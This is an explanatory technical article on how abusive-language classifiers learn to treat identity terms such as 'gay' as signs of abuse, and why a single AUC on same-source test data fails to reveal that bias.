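# How Abusive-Language Classifiers Generalise to New Identity Contexts, and What AUC Does Not Measure

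## Abusive-language classifiers, their test sets and the AUC

An abusive-language classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to call a piece of text, such as a comment under a news article, abusive. News sites and social-media platforms use classifiers to decide which posts to publish, hide or pass to a moderator, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large to read by hand. Researchers usually report a classifier's performance as one number, the AUC, which is high on the usual tests, at about 0.96 out of 1 for the Wikipedia classifiers described below. Yet *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. A classifier can make this mistake and still have a high AUC because of how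 researchers build their test data and how the AUC is calculated.

### From text to action

Most of these classifiers take one text at a time, without the surrounding conversation or any information about the writer. They output a score between 0 and 1, and its meaning depends on what they were trained to predict. In *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked at least ten people whether each comment was an attack. They trained some models on the majority verdict, so the score estimates the probability that most people would see an attack. They trained others on the share of people who saw an attack, so a score of 0.7 estimates that seven in ten would. Neither score measures how bad the attack is, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that divides readers.

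Before a system can flag texts, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags them. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes commenting software for news sites, rejects comments that score above a default threshold of 0.8. Other sites use scores only to sort the moderators' queue. The effect of a classifier's errors depends on how a site uses the scores. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". A site that deletes everything above the threshold makes it harder to discuss topics where the word naturally comes up, as Dixon and colleagues point out. On a site where moderators check every comment before publication, highest scores first, the same comments may appear sooner than others.

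At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of non-abusive texts that the system flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of abusive texts that it misses. As the threshold rises, the false-positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false-negative rate rises or stays the same.

### Abusive, toxic and hateful

"Abusive language" is an umbrella term for toxic, hateful, sexist or offensive text, and each dataset's creators decide for themselves what counts. Dixon and colleagues call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hate speech, unlike toxicity, has to involve a social group. Yin and Zubiaga's survey *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) defines it as speech that attacks or promotes hate towards a group, or a member of one, on the basis of identity. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022)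 also treats the link to group membership as a defining feature.

Two examples from Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, show how much the labels can differ. "Stop editing this, you dumbass" is toxic but unrelated to any group. "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman" demeans women without using an abusive word.

An AUC depends on how the test set defines its labels. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, labels text as hate, abuse or neutral. Its definition of abuse includes swearing, and neutral text cannot contain any bad language, so a cheerful message between friends with one swear word in it cannot be neutral. A classifier that flagged the message would be correct under those labels. A high AUC for toxicity is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier detects hate speech.

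### Where the test set comes from

Abuse is rare, which makes examples hard to collect. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but only 0.9% were personal attacks, too few to train a classifier on. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The combined set was 11.7% attacks, and by these figures about 97% of the attacks in it came from the blocked users.

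Crowd workers labelled every comment by majority vote. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers split the comments at random, using three parts for training, one for tuning the models and one for testing. The best model reached an AUC of 0.966 on the tuning part. Dixon and colleagues used a similar method with toxicity labels. They trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, tested on 31,866 held out from the same source, and got an average AUC of 0.960.

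A random split guards against memorisation, since the model was not trained on the test comments. But it also makes the two parts alike in every other respect. They come from the same site and the same years, and were sampled in the same way and labelled by the same crowd under the same instructions. If a harmless word happens to occur with abuse in the training part, it will in the test part too, and a classifier that relies on the word will score higher for it. Test data held out in this way make up the original test set, whereas out-of-distribution data have a different mix of groups, topics, sources or uses.

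In 2016, Waseem and Hovy published a widely used set of 16,165 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. They had searched for words likely to turn up abuse, and many of the tweets they collected are about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues found that "football" and "sport" therefore occur almost only in the abusive tweets. They trained a classifier on the set and ran it on 500 other tweets that mention football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found at most 5% abusive. A single account also wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the set, so a model could do well on those by learning one person's style.

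Testing within the dataset does not reveal this. Wiegand and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged texts that are abusive with the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags. They averaged the score over the abusive and non-abusive classes. The classifier scored 80.5 on held-out portions of the same tweets, but only between 53 and 62 on five other datasets.

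How much a classifier's performance drops on new data depends on the dataset. A classifier trained on an enlarged version of the Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on a Twitter set sampled almost at random, close to the 87.3 of a classifier trained on that Twitter set itself. On three datasets built around chosen topics or search words, it scored only 60 to 64. Yin and Zubiaga found significant drops for every type of model that researchers had tested on another dataset, in some cases over 30 points of F1, and concluded that the field had severely overestimated its classifiers. Part of the drop reflects differences in how datasets define hate speech rather than a flaw in the classifier, but this explains the football result less well. Classifiers can learn in the same way to treat identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group, as signs of abuse.

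### The ROC curve and the AUC

Take seven comments. Three are abusive, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Four are not, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The error rates depend on where the threshold sits:

| Threshold | Abusive comments caught | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
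| 0.15 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3/4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of abusive texts caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. AUC is the area under this curve. In this example, the curve has height 2/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 11/12, or about 0.917.

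The same number comes out of a simpler exercise. Pair each abusive comment with each non-abusive one, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and count the pairs in which the abusive comment scores higher. Only one pair is in the wrong order: the abusive comment at 0.4 sits below the harmless one at 0.6. That leaves 11 of 12. In general, for a random abusive text with score S⁺ and a random non-abusive text with score S⁻,

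AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and scores handed out at random give 0.5 on average.

Much of AUC's appeal is that it doesn't require a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, note that the choice of threshold can change results drastically, and that many users want the raw scores anyway, to rank comments.

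AUC also does not depend on the share of abusive examples. In Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample, a program that never flags anything would be right 99.1% of the time, so plain accuracy is nearly useless. The program's AUC would be 0.5, since every pair is a tie. In the small example, ten copies of each harmless comment would give 110 correct pairs out of 120, leaving the AUC at 0.917. This holds only if the extra comments resemble the existing ones. A thousand new harmless comments of an unfamiliar kind could change the AUC considerably, but it would still be one average over all pairs, whichever groups the texts mention.

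### Three kinds of new identity context

An identity context is the combination of the group a text mentions and how the text mentions that group, such as in an insult, a self-description or a news report. A context can be new to a classifier in three ways, and each requires different test data.

Researchers can test how a classifier responds to identity by changing the identity term and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. They use templates, which are sentence frames such as "I am a ___" with a slot for the identity term, or more generally counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that differ only in a chosen feature. Even changing a name can change the score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports a toxicity score of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna".

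Problems can also arise when the group is missing from the training data or rarely mentioned in it. Dixon and colleagues found the word "transgender" in 0.02% of their comments, or about 25 of the 127,820 used for training. A test set drawn the same way would have about six. Even if the classifier got all six wrong, the overall AUC would barely change.

In the remaining case, a group that appears often in the classifier's training data is mentioned in an unfamiliar way. The standard example is a slur that its targets have reclaimed as a friendly word among themselves, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits language models on such slurs. The right label can change even when the words do not, so swapping identity terms will not reveal the problem. Testing for it requires collecting real uses and having people who understand them choose the labels.

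### Perspective API and its successors

Researchers developed many of the measures for these failures around Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the service to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. It launched in 2017, and outsiders soon noticed that it gave high scores to harmless comments containing words like "black" or "gay". Jigsaw responded with open research. Dixon and colleagues and Borkan and colleagues all worked there, and Borkan and colleagues released nearly two million labelled comments, 450,000 of them annotated for the identities they mention.

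The service became very large. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, put the peak at 500 million requests a day, going by a Jigsaw figure from 2021. In their count, 241 papers use or study Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline model to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
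| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text before training language models | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers (the three middle rows), Perspective was the measuring instrument, so its errors about a group carried over into the findings or the filtered data. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers that users could pin, so two studies of Perspective from different years may have tested different models. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored one benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

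Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Old results can therefore still be inspected, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to change one word in a sentence and see how Perspective scores the new version.

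Large language models, the general text-generating systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work. Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). For some formats, the company aims to give AI more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). Staff complain that the systems miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up. Meta responds that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). These averages do not measure how well the systems judge posts about particular groups.

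With many of these models, a moderator can define abuse in the prompt (the instructions that accompany each text) instead of relying on the definition in the training labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes how Llama Guard, Meta's family of moderation models, can take a new policy without retraining. An error rate or an AUC then applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and both need to be measured again when the policy is reworded.

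The output may also change from a score to a label. *AfriHate* prompts a model to choose which of three definitions fits a tweet, and the model's answer has no score attached. If a model answers only "abusive" or "not abusive", the ROC curve has a single point between its two corners, and the AUC is the average of the share of abusive texts it labels "abusive" and the share of non-abusive texts it labels "not abusive".

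## How identity words become signs of abuse, and why the original test set rewards it

A classifier learns to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse in the same way it learns to treat "football" as one. Each word occurs more often in the abusive training texts than in the harmless ones, so the classifier makes fewer training errors if it raises the score of any text containing it.

### Where the imbalance comes from

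Harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so dataset builders rarely rely on random sampling alone. Some add to a random sample, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with comments by blocked users. Others search for chosen words or contentious topics, which turns up many hostile texts about groups that people attack but few ordinary texts that mention the same groups.

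Wiegand and colleagues counted 256 mentions of the word "Jew" in one collection built around chosen topics. Almost 80% of them were in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts in the collection were abusive. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were also among the words most predictive of abuse in this data, because antisemitic users claim that Jews control the American media. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid correlated strongly with abuse.

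The search words used to collect tweets can also become correlated with the labels. In the 2016 tweets about racism and sexism, the search term "WomenAgainstFeminism" correlates with abuse and "gamergate" with harmless tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted the 17 search words from the texts, the F1 score on held-out tweets fell from 80.5 to 76.3. When they deleted 25 topic words that they judged unrelated to abuse, such as "football" and "announcer", it fell to 74.7. Several points of the score therefore came from a small set of words that are weak evidence of whether a tweet is abusive.

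The harmless texts matter as much as the abusive ones. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that the benign comments in the Wikipedia data tend to be about topics specific to the platform. People arguing about how to edit an article probably have little reason to mention sexual orientation or religion, so identity terms could be scarce among the harmless comments even though nobody used them as search words.

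Sampling is not the only cause, however. Garg and colleagues describe an experiment that applied both sampling methods to a single large dataset, where the source of the texts turned out to matter more than the method. Abuse also falls on some groups more than others in the world outside the dataset. Civil Comments, the collection that Borkan and colleagues released, is an archive of discussions on news sites and not the product of a search for abuse, and its toxicity rates still differ widely by the identity that a comment mentions:

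| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Anything (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Female identity | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Male identity | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender identity | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual identity | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| Homosexual identity | 10,997 | 28.38% |

Raters marked the identities by reading the comments, so the counts include phrases like "same-sex marriage" as well as single words. Comments about all five identities, including the majority ones, are toxic more often than average. This is partly because of which comments raters checked for identity. They checked only about a quarter of all comments, and *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 11% of those were toxic. Compared with that 11%, comments about men and women are only slightly more likely to be toxic, while comments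 about gay people are still more than twice as likely.

### What the frequency of a word tells a classifier

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often some of them occur in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments and in 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set are toxic, and a random split makes the share in the training set about the same. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a comment is toxic if it contains the word:

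P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

In terms of comments, roughly 640 of the 127,820 training comments contain "gay", and about 370 of those are toxic. A classifier that saw only this word, and had to guess, would be right more often than wrong if it guessed "toxic". The same calculation for other terms gives very different answers:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
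|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

These figures are rough. Because of rounding alone, the value for "gay" could be between about 48% and 68%, and the values for rare terms are much less certain. The figure for "bisexual", 0.01% of toxic comments, is based on about one comment. Still, the association clearly depends on the source. On Wikipedia the word "heterosexual" is, if anything, a sign that a comment is harmless, whereas comments about heterosexual people in Civil Comments are nearly three times as toxic as the average.

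The calculation also explains the high score for "I am a gay man". Suppose a simple classifier adds up the evidence from each word separately. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.24% of non-toxic ones, so its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 13. If the other four words are neutral, the sentence scores 0.58, compared with 0.096 for a sentence containing only neutral words.

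Dixon and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, which also take neighbouring words into account and could in principle tell a self-description from an insult. But training changes a network only in response to its errors, and about 270 harmless examples of "gay", spread over many kinds of sentence, do little to correct the crude rule that the word signals abuse. Dixon and colleagues attribute the failure to this shortage of data.

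A word provides no evidence of toxicity if it is independent of the label. If "gay" appeared in 0.5% of toxic comments and 0.5% of the others, the same formula would give 0.005 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.096, which is the chance that a comment picked at random is toxic. Template sets have this property because each identity term occurs equally often in abusive and harmless sentences.

### What the word is worth in AUC

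Take a classifier that gives every comment the same score, except for a higher one if the comment contains "gay". Let *a* be the share of toxic comments with the word and *b* the share of non-toxic comments with it. If we pair a random toxic comment with a random non-toxic one, the order is right with probability *a*(1 − *b*), wrong with probability *b*(1 − *a*), and tied otherwise. With ties counting as half,

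AUC = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

For the Wikipedia data, this is ½ + ½(0.03 − 0.0024), or about 0.514. On a template set, *a* equals *b*, so the AUC is 0.5.

One word adds 0.014 to the AUC, while the AUCs of the three kinds of neural network in the gender experiment described below differ by only 0.019 on the original test. A dataset can also contain many words with the same sort of imbalance. In a real classifier the gain from "gay" would be smaller, because the classifier could often detect the same toxic comments from other words.

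A random split keeps *a* and *b* the same in the training and test sets, apart from chance differences, so using the word improves scores on the original test set just as it did on the training data. The split also affects the classifier's design, because researchers usually try several settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data from the same source. This favours settings that exploit identity terms more fully.

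### What happens when the association reverses

Adragna and colleagues tested this by controlling how strongly identity was correlated with toxicity. They balanced comments from Civil Comments so that half were toxic and half were about a chosen group. In one part of the training data, 80% of the comments about the group were toxic and 80% of the others were harmless. In the other part, both figures were 90%. In the test data, both were 10%, so comments about the group were mostly harmless and the others were mostly toxic. The classifier was a logistic regression that took as input a language model's numerical summary of each comment.

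| Comments about | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy with the association reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 48.2% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 48.6% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 55.7% |
| People with a mental illness or learning disability | 83.0% | 63.0% |

A rule that labelled every comment about the group toxic and every other comment harmless would score 85% on the familiar data and 10% on the reversed data. The trained classifier did no better than this rule on the familiar data. Its results on the reversed data show that it had also learned something else, but it still did no better than chance there for Black people and Muslims.

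Classifiers that score almost the same on familiar data can score very differently when the association is reversed. Adragna and colleagues replaced the summaries with simpler ones, sums or averages of numerical representations of the words, and gave the classifier an explicit marker for the group. Averaged over the four groups, the two versions scored 84.5% and 85.1% on familiar data. With the association reversed, the version with sums scored 56.5% and the version with averages scored 12.0%, close to the score of the rule that looks only at the group. Adragna and colleagues attribute the difference to comment length, which affects a sum but not an average. Length is a clue in the Wikipedia data too, where Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be shorter.

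Adragna and colleagues also tried a training method favouring clues that work equally well in both parts of the training data. For comments about Black people, it raised accuracy on the reversed data from 48.2% to 58.1% but lowered accuracy on familiar data from 85.3% to 80.6%. Anyone who chose between the two methods by their accuracy on familiar data would have kept the one that did worse on the reversed data.

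The association in this experiment is far stronger than in real comments. About 28% of the comments about Black people in Civil Comments are toxic, compared with 80% or 90% in the experiment, and a real change of website would rarely reverse the association. The drops therefore don't predict how a deployed system would perform. They do show that a standard classifier will use identity to predict toxicity when that helps on the training data, and that testing on held-out data of the same kind will not detect this.

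### The gender experiment

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) set the pattern for later work by comparing classifiers' AUC on the original test set with their AUC on template sentences. The classifiers were trained on two collections of tweets.

The sexism dataset has about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist and all labelled by experts. It draws on the 2016 set collected with search words, but leaves out that set's racist tweets. The abuse dataset has about 60,000 tweets, of which 18.5% are abusive or hateful. These tweets were collected over several rounds of random and targeted sampling, and crowd workers labelled them.

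For the template set, Park and colleagues wrote frames such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and "I hate (identity term)". They filled the frames with offensive words like "filthy" and "idiotic", harmless ones like "nice" and "happy", and pairs of gender terms like "man" and "woman". This gave 576 pairs, or 1,152 sentences. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the gender term and have the same label, so gender does not predict the label.

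Park and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects informative short phrases; a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the tweet word by word; and a GRU with attention, which can give some words more weight than others. Each network started with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. These were either random or pretrained by other researchers on large amounts of text, such as the word2vec vectors from Google News. Park's team chose the settings by original AUC on validation data and averaged the results of ten runs.

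| Network and starting vectors | Sexism data: original AUC | Sexism data: template AUC | Abuse data: original AUC | Abuse data: template AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.926 | 0.893 |
| CNN, word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| GRU, random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.919 | 0.850 |
| GRU, word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
| GRU with attention, random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.927 | 0.914 |
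| GRU with attention, word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.999 |

The original AUCs of the CNN with word2vec differ by 0.05 between the two datasets, while its template AUCs differ by 0.364. One could not have predicted from its original AUC of 0.906 on the sexism data that it would do little better than chance on sentences as simple as "You are a nice woman".

Park and colleagues also compared the error rates for the two genders at a threshold. For the same CNN on the sexism data, the gap between male and female sentences was 26 percentage points in the false-positive rate and 31 points in the false-negative rate. In every experiment the bias was towards female terms. They attribute this to how often female terms appear in the sexist tweets and to the lack of harmless tweets to balance them. On the abuse data, no gap reached 5 points.

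They then tried three remedies on the sexism data. They replaced the word2vec vectors with a version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. They added a copy of the training tweets with the gender terms swapped, so that "woman" and "man" occurred equally often with each label. And they trained the network on the abuse data first and on the sexism data afterwards. The results for the two recurrent networks were as follows, with the gaps in percentage points:

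| Network | Remedy | Original AUC | Template AUC | False-negative gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 30.1 | 25.4 |
| GRU | Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| GRU | New vectors and gender swap | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| GRU | Abuse data first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| GRU | All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| GRU with attention | None | 0.890 | 0.631 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
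| GRU with attention | Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.667 | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| GRU with attention | New vectors and gender swap | 0.877 | 0.689 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| GRU with attention | Abuse data first | 0.874 | 0.756 | 31.0 | 21.2 |
| GRU with attention | All three | 0.855 | 0.912 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

With all three remedies, the original AUC of the GRU with attention fell from 0.890 to 0.855, while its template AUC rose from 0.631 to 0.912. Judged by the original test alone, the remedies seem to have failed on this network. The CNN's template AUC rose less, from 0.635 to 0.703, and its original AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.884.

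Every remedy lowered AUC on the original test set. Park and colleagues suspect that the changes also disturb useful features, and that training on the abuse data hurts because detecting abuse and detecting sexism are different tasks. But even a perfect remedy should lower AUC somewhat, because the original test set contains the association that the remedy removes. Gender swapping alone lowered AUC by 0.008 to 0.011. The experiment cannot show how much of that drop came from disturbing useful features and how much from removing the association.

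### What a low AUC on templates means

The other results do not support reading the fall from 0.906 to 0.635 as the size of the gender bias. The GRU with random vectors had the lowest template AUC, at 0.536, but its gaps between the genders were only about 13 points, the smallest of any untreated network on the sexism data. A network that ranks the template sentences almost at random will make many mistakes about both men and women.

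The effects of the remedies also suggest that the gaps and the template AUC measure different faults. Gender swapping nearly closed the gaps for the plain GRU but raised its template AUC by only 0.024. Training first on the abuse data raised the template AUC by 0.128 but left most of the gap in place.

There is also a limit to how much gender alone can lower the AUC. Suppose a classifier ranks every abusive sentence about women above every harmless sentence about women, and does the same for men, but gives sentences about women higher scores throughout. Half of all pairs compare an abusive and a harmless sentence about the same gender, and the classifier orders these correctly. It also correctly orders the quarter that compare an abusive sentence about a woman with a harmless one about a man. It can only misorder the remaining quarter, which compare an abusive sentence about a man with a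 harmless one about a woman, so the AUC cannot fall below 0.75.

None of the untreated networks on the sexism data had a template AUC above 0.661, so they must also have misranked sentences about the same gender. Different scores for words of the same gender, such as "woman" and "female", could account for part of this. The more obvious explanation is that the networks had not learned what the other words in the templates mean. Park and colleagues took the adjectives and verbs from the vocabulary of the data, but a word can appear in a set of 18,000 tweets too rarely, or in the wrong places, for a network to learn that it is an insult. Pretrained word vectors, which are built from much larger collections of text, raised the template AUC for every network on both datasets, but on the sexism data they also widened the gaps between the genders.

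The labels in the sexism data may also not match those in the templates. Networks trained on that data learned to detect sexism, but the templates count any sentence with an offensive word as abusive. For example, "You are an idiotic man" is an insult, but an expert might well not call it sexist. The labels in the abuse data fit the templates much better, which could explain part of the near-perfect score of 0.999. Park and colleagues attribute the result to the size, class balance and careful collection of the abuse data, but the two datasets differ in all of these respects, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

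The design can also miss bias because every template sentence contains a gender term. If a classifier raised the score of any sentence that mentioned either gender, all 1,152 scores would go up together, and neither the template AUC nor the gap between the genders would show it. Users would still see harmless posts about men and women score higher than harmless posts about the weather.

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) repeated the comparison for misogyny in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*. They trained a classifier on 4,000 English tweets and tested it on 1,000 others and on 1,464 template sentences about women. They dropped identity terms that occurred fewer than three times in the data, so that they would not mistake the classifier's unfamiliarity with a word for bias. The AUC was 0.717 on the tweets and 0.634 on the templates. Park and colleagues also found a fall, but this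 one is much smaller, largely because the AUC on the tweets was already low.

Nozza and colleagues then added harmless tweets containing the over-represented terms to the training data, matched by length. This halved the differences in false-positive rate between the terms. The template AUC rose only to 0.644, and adding random tweets instead brought it to 0.638. As in the gender experiment, the classifier treated the terms more equally but became only slightly better at ranking the sentences.

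Their filter dealt with rare identity terms but not with rare verbs and adjectives. *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020), a report on a competition to detect misogyny in Italian tweets, shows that both kinds of rare word cause errors. The competing systems misclassified about 39% of the template sentences with "nonna" (grandmother) and about 48% of those with the verbs "malmenare" (to beat up) and "seviziare" (to torture). One sentence they wrongly labelled harmless said that a woman should be tortured. That error occurred because the verb was rare in the training data, not because of an association between women and abuse.

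### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers can have nearly the same original AUC and treat identity very differently. In the gender experiment, the GRU with new vectors and gender swapping has an original AUC of 0.873, and the GRU with attention that was trained on the abuse data first has 0.874. The gap in false-negative rates between the genders is less than 1 point for the first model and 31 points for the second. Yet the second has the higher template AUC, 0.756 against 0.667, so even both AUCs together do not show which model treats men and women alike.

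The same thing happens with the pretrained language models that replaced those older networks. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained 14 such models, with between 12 million and 400 million parameters, on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of toxic texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed. To measure unequal treatment, they compared texts that mention a topic such as religion with texts that do not, and took the larger of the gap in the share of toxic texts caught and the gap in the false-positive rate.

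On Civil Comments all the models were about 95% accurate, but the gap differed by up to 0.10 between models. The clearest case comes from HateXplain, where Baldini and colleagues trained each model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the model's last layers. For DeBERTa-large, the largest model tested, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, so the seed alone could place it among the best or the worst models on that gap.

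The test set contains only 468 texts that mention religion, so a modest number of changed decisions can shift these rates substantially. The rates also depend on the threshold. Two versions of a model might rank the texts similarly but have different rates, so the result is about equal accuracy, not equal AUC.

Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak (−0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain), so size is not a reliable safeguard. The gap also varied between groups within the same broad topic. For BERT, one of the mid-sized models, the gap on Civil Comments was 0.20 for texts that mention Muslims and 0.06 for texts that mention Jews.

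More training data helped on Civil Comments, where the gap for religion kept shrinking after accuracy levelled off, so a team that used accuracy to decide when to stop collecting data would have stopped too early. On HateXplain, which is about a hundredth of the size, the gap showed no clear trend.

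## What a single AUC averages together

Classifiers that treat identity groups very differently can have nearly the same AUC because the AUC is an average over pairs of texts, and most pairs don't involve a given group. Splitting the average into parts shows how much each part counts.

### Four kinds of pair

Take one identity group. The comments that mention it are the subgroup, and the rest of the data is the background. Every pair behind the AUC consists of an abusive comment and a harmless one, and each can come from the subgroup or the background, so there are four kinds of pair. Let *a* be the share of abusive comments that mention the group and *b* the share of harmless comments that mention it. Then

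AUC = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) × AUC(B, B) + *ab* × AUC(S, S) + (1 − *a*)*b* × AUC(B, S) + *a*(1 − *b*) × AUC(S, B).

B stands for background and S for subgroup. The first letter in each bracket gives the source of the abusive comment, and the second gives the source of the harmless one. Each of the four terms is an ordinary AUC for one kind of pair, multiplied by that kind's share of all pairs.

The formula is exact, because sorting the pairs into four groups before counting the correctly ordered ones does not change the total. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) derives the split this way. The earlier formula, ½ + ½(*a* − *b*), is the special case of a classifier whose score depends only on one word. Scores are then tied within the subgroup and within the background, so AUC(S, S) and AUC(B, B) are both 0.5, while AUC(S, B) is 1 and AUC(B,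 S) is 0.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general version for any number of non-overlapping groups. With *K* groups there are *K*² kinds of pair, and only *K* of them compare comments about the same group. With 50 groups of equal size and equal rates of abuse, 98% of pairs compare comments about different groups. Averaging the groups' own AUCs therefore does not give the overall AUC, as Sudjianto and Liu (2025) stress in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*.

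### A group that makes up 2% of the comments

Imagine a test set of 10,000 comments, of which 200 mention the group. Of these 200, 56 (28%) are abusive and 144 are harmless. Among the other 9,800, 784 (8%) are abusive and 9,016 are harmless. These rates are close to the ones in Civil Comments for comments about gay people and for all comments. Pairing each abusive comment with each harmless one gives about 7.7 million pairs:

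| Abusive comment from | Harmless comment from | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 784 × 9,016 = 7,068,544 | 91.9% |
| Subgroup | Background | 56 × 9,016 = 504,896 | 6.6% |
| Background | Subgroup | 784 × 144 = 112,896 | 1.5% |
| Subgroup | Subgroup | 56 × 144 = 8,064 | 0.1% |

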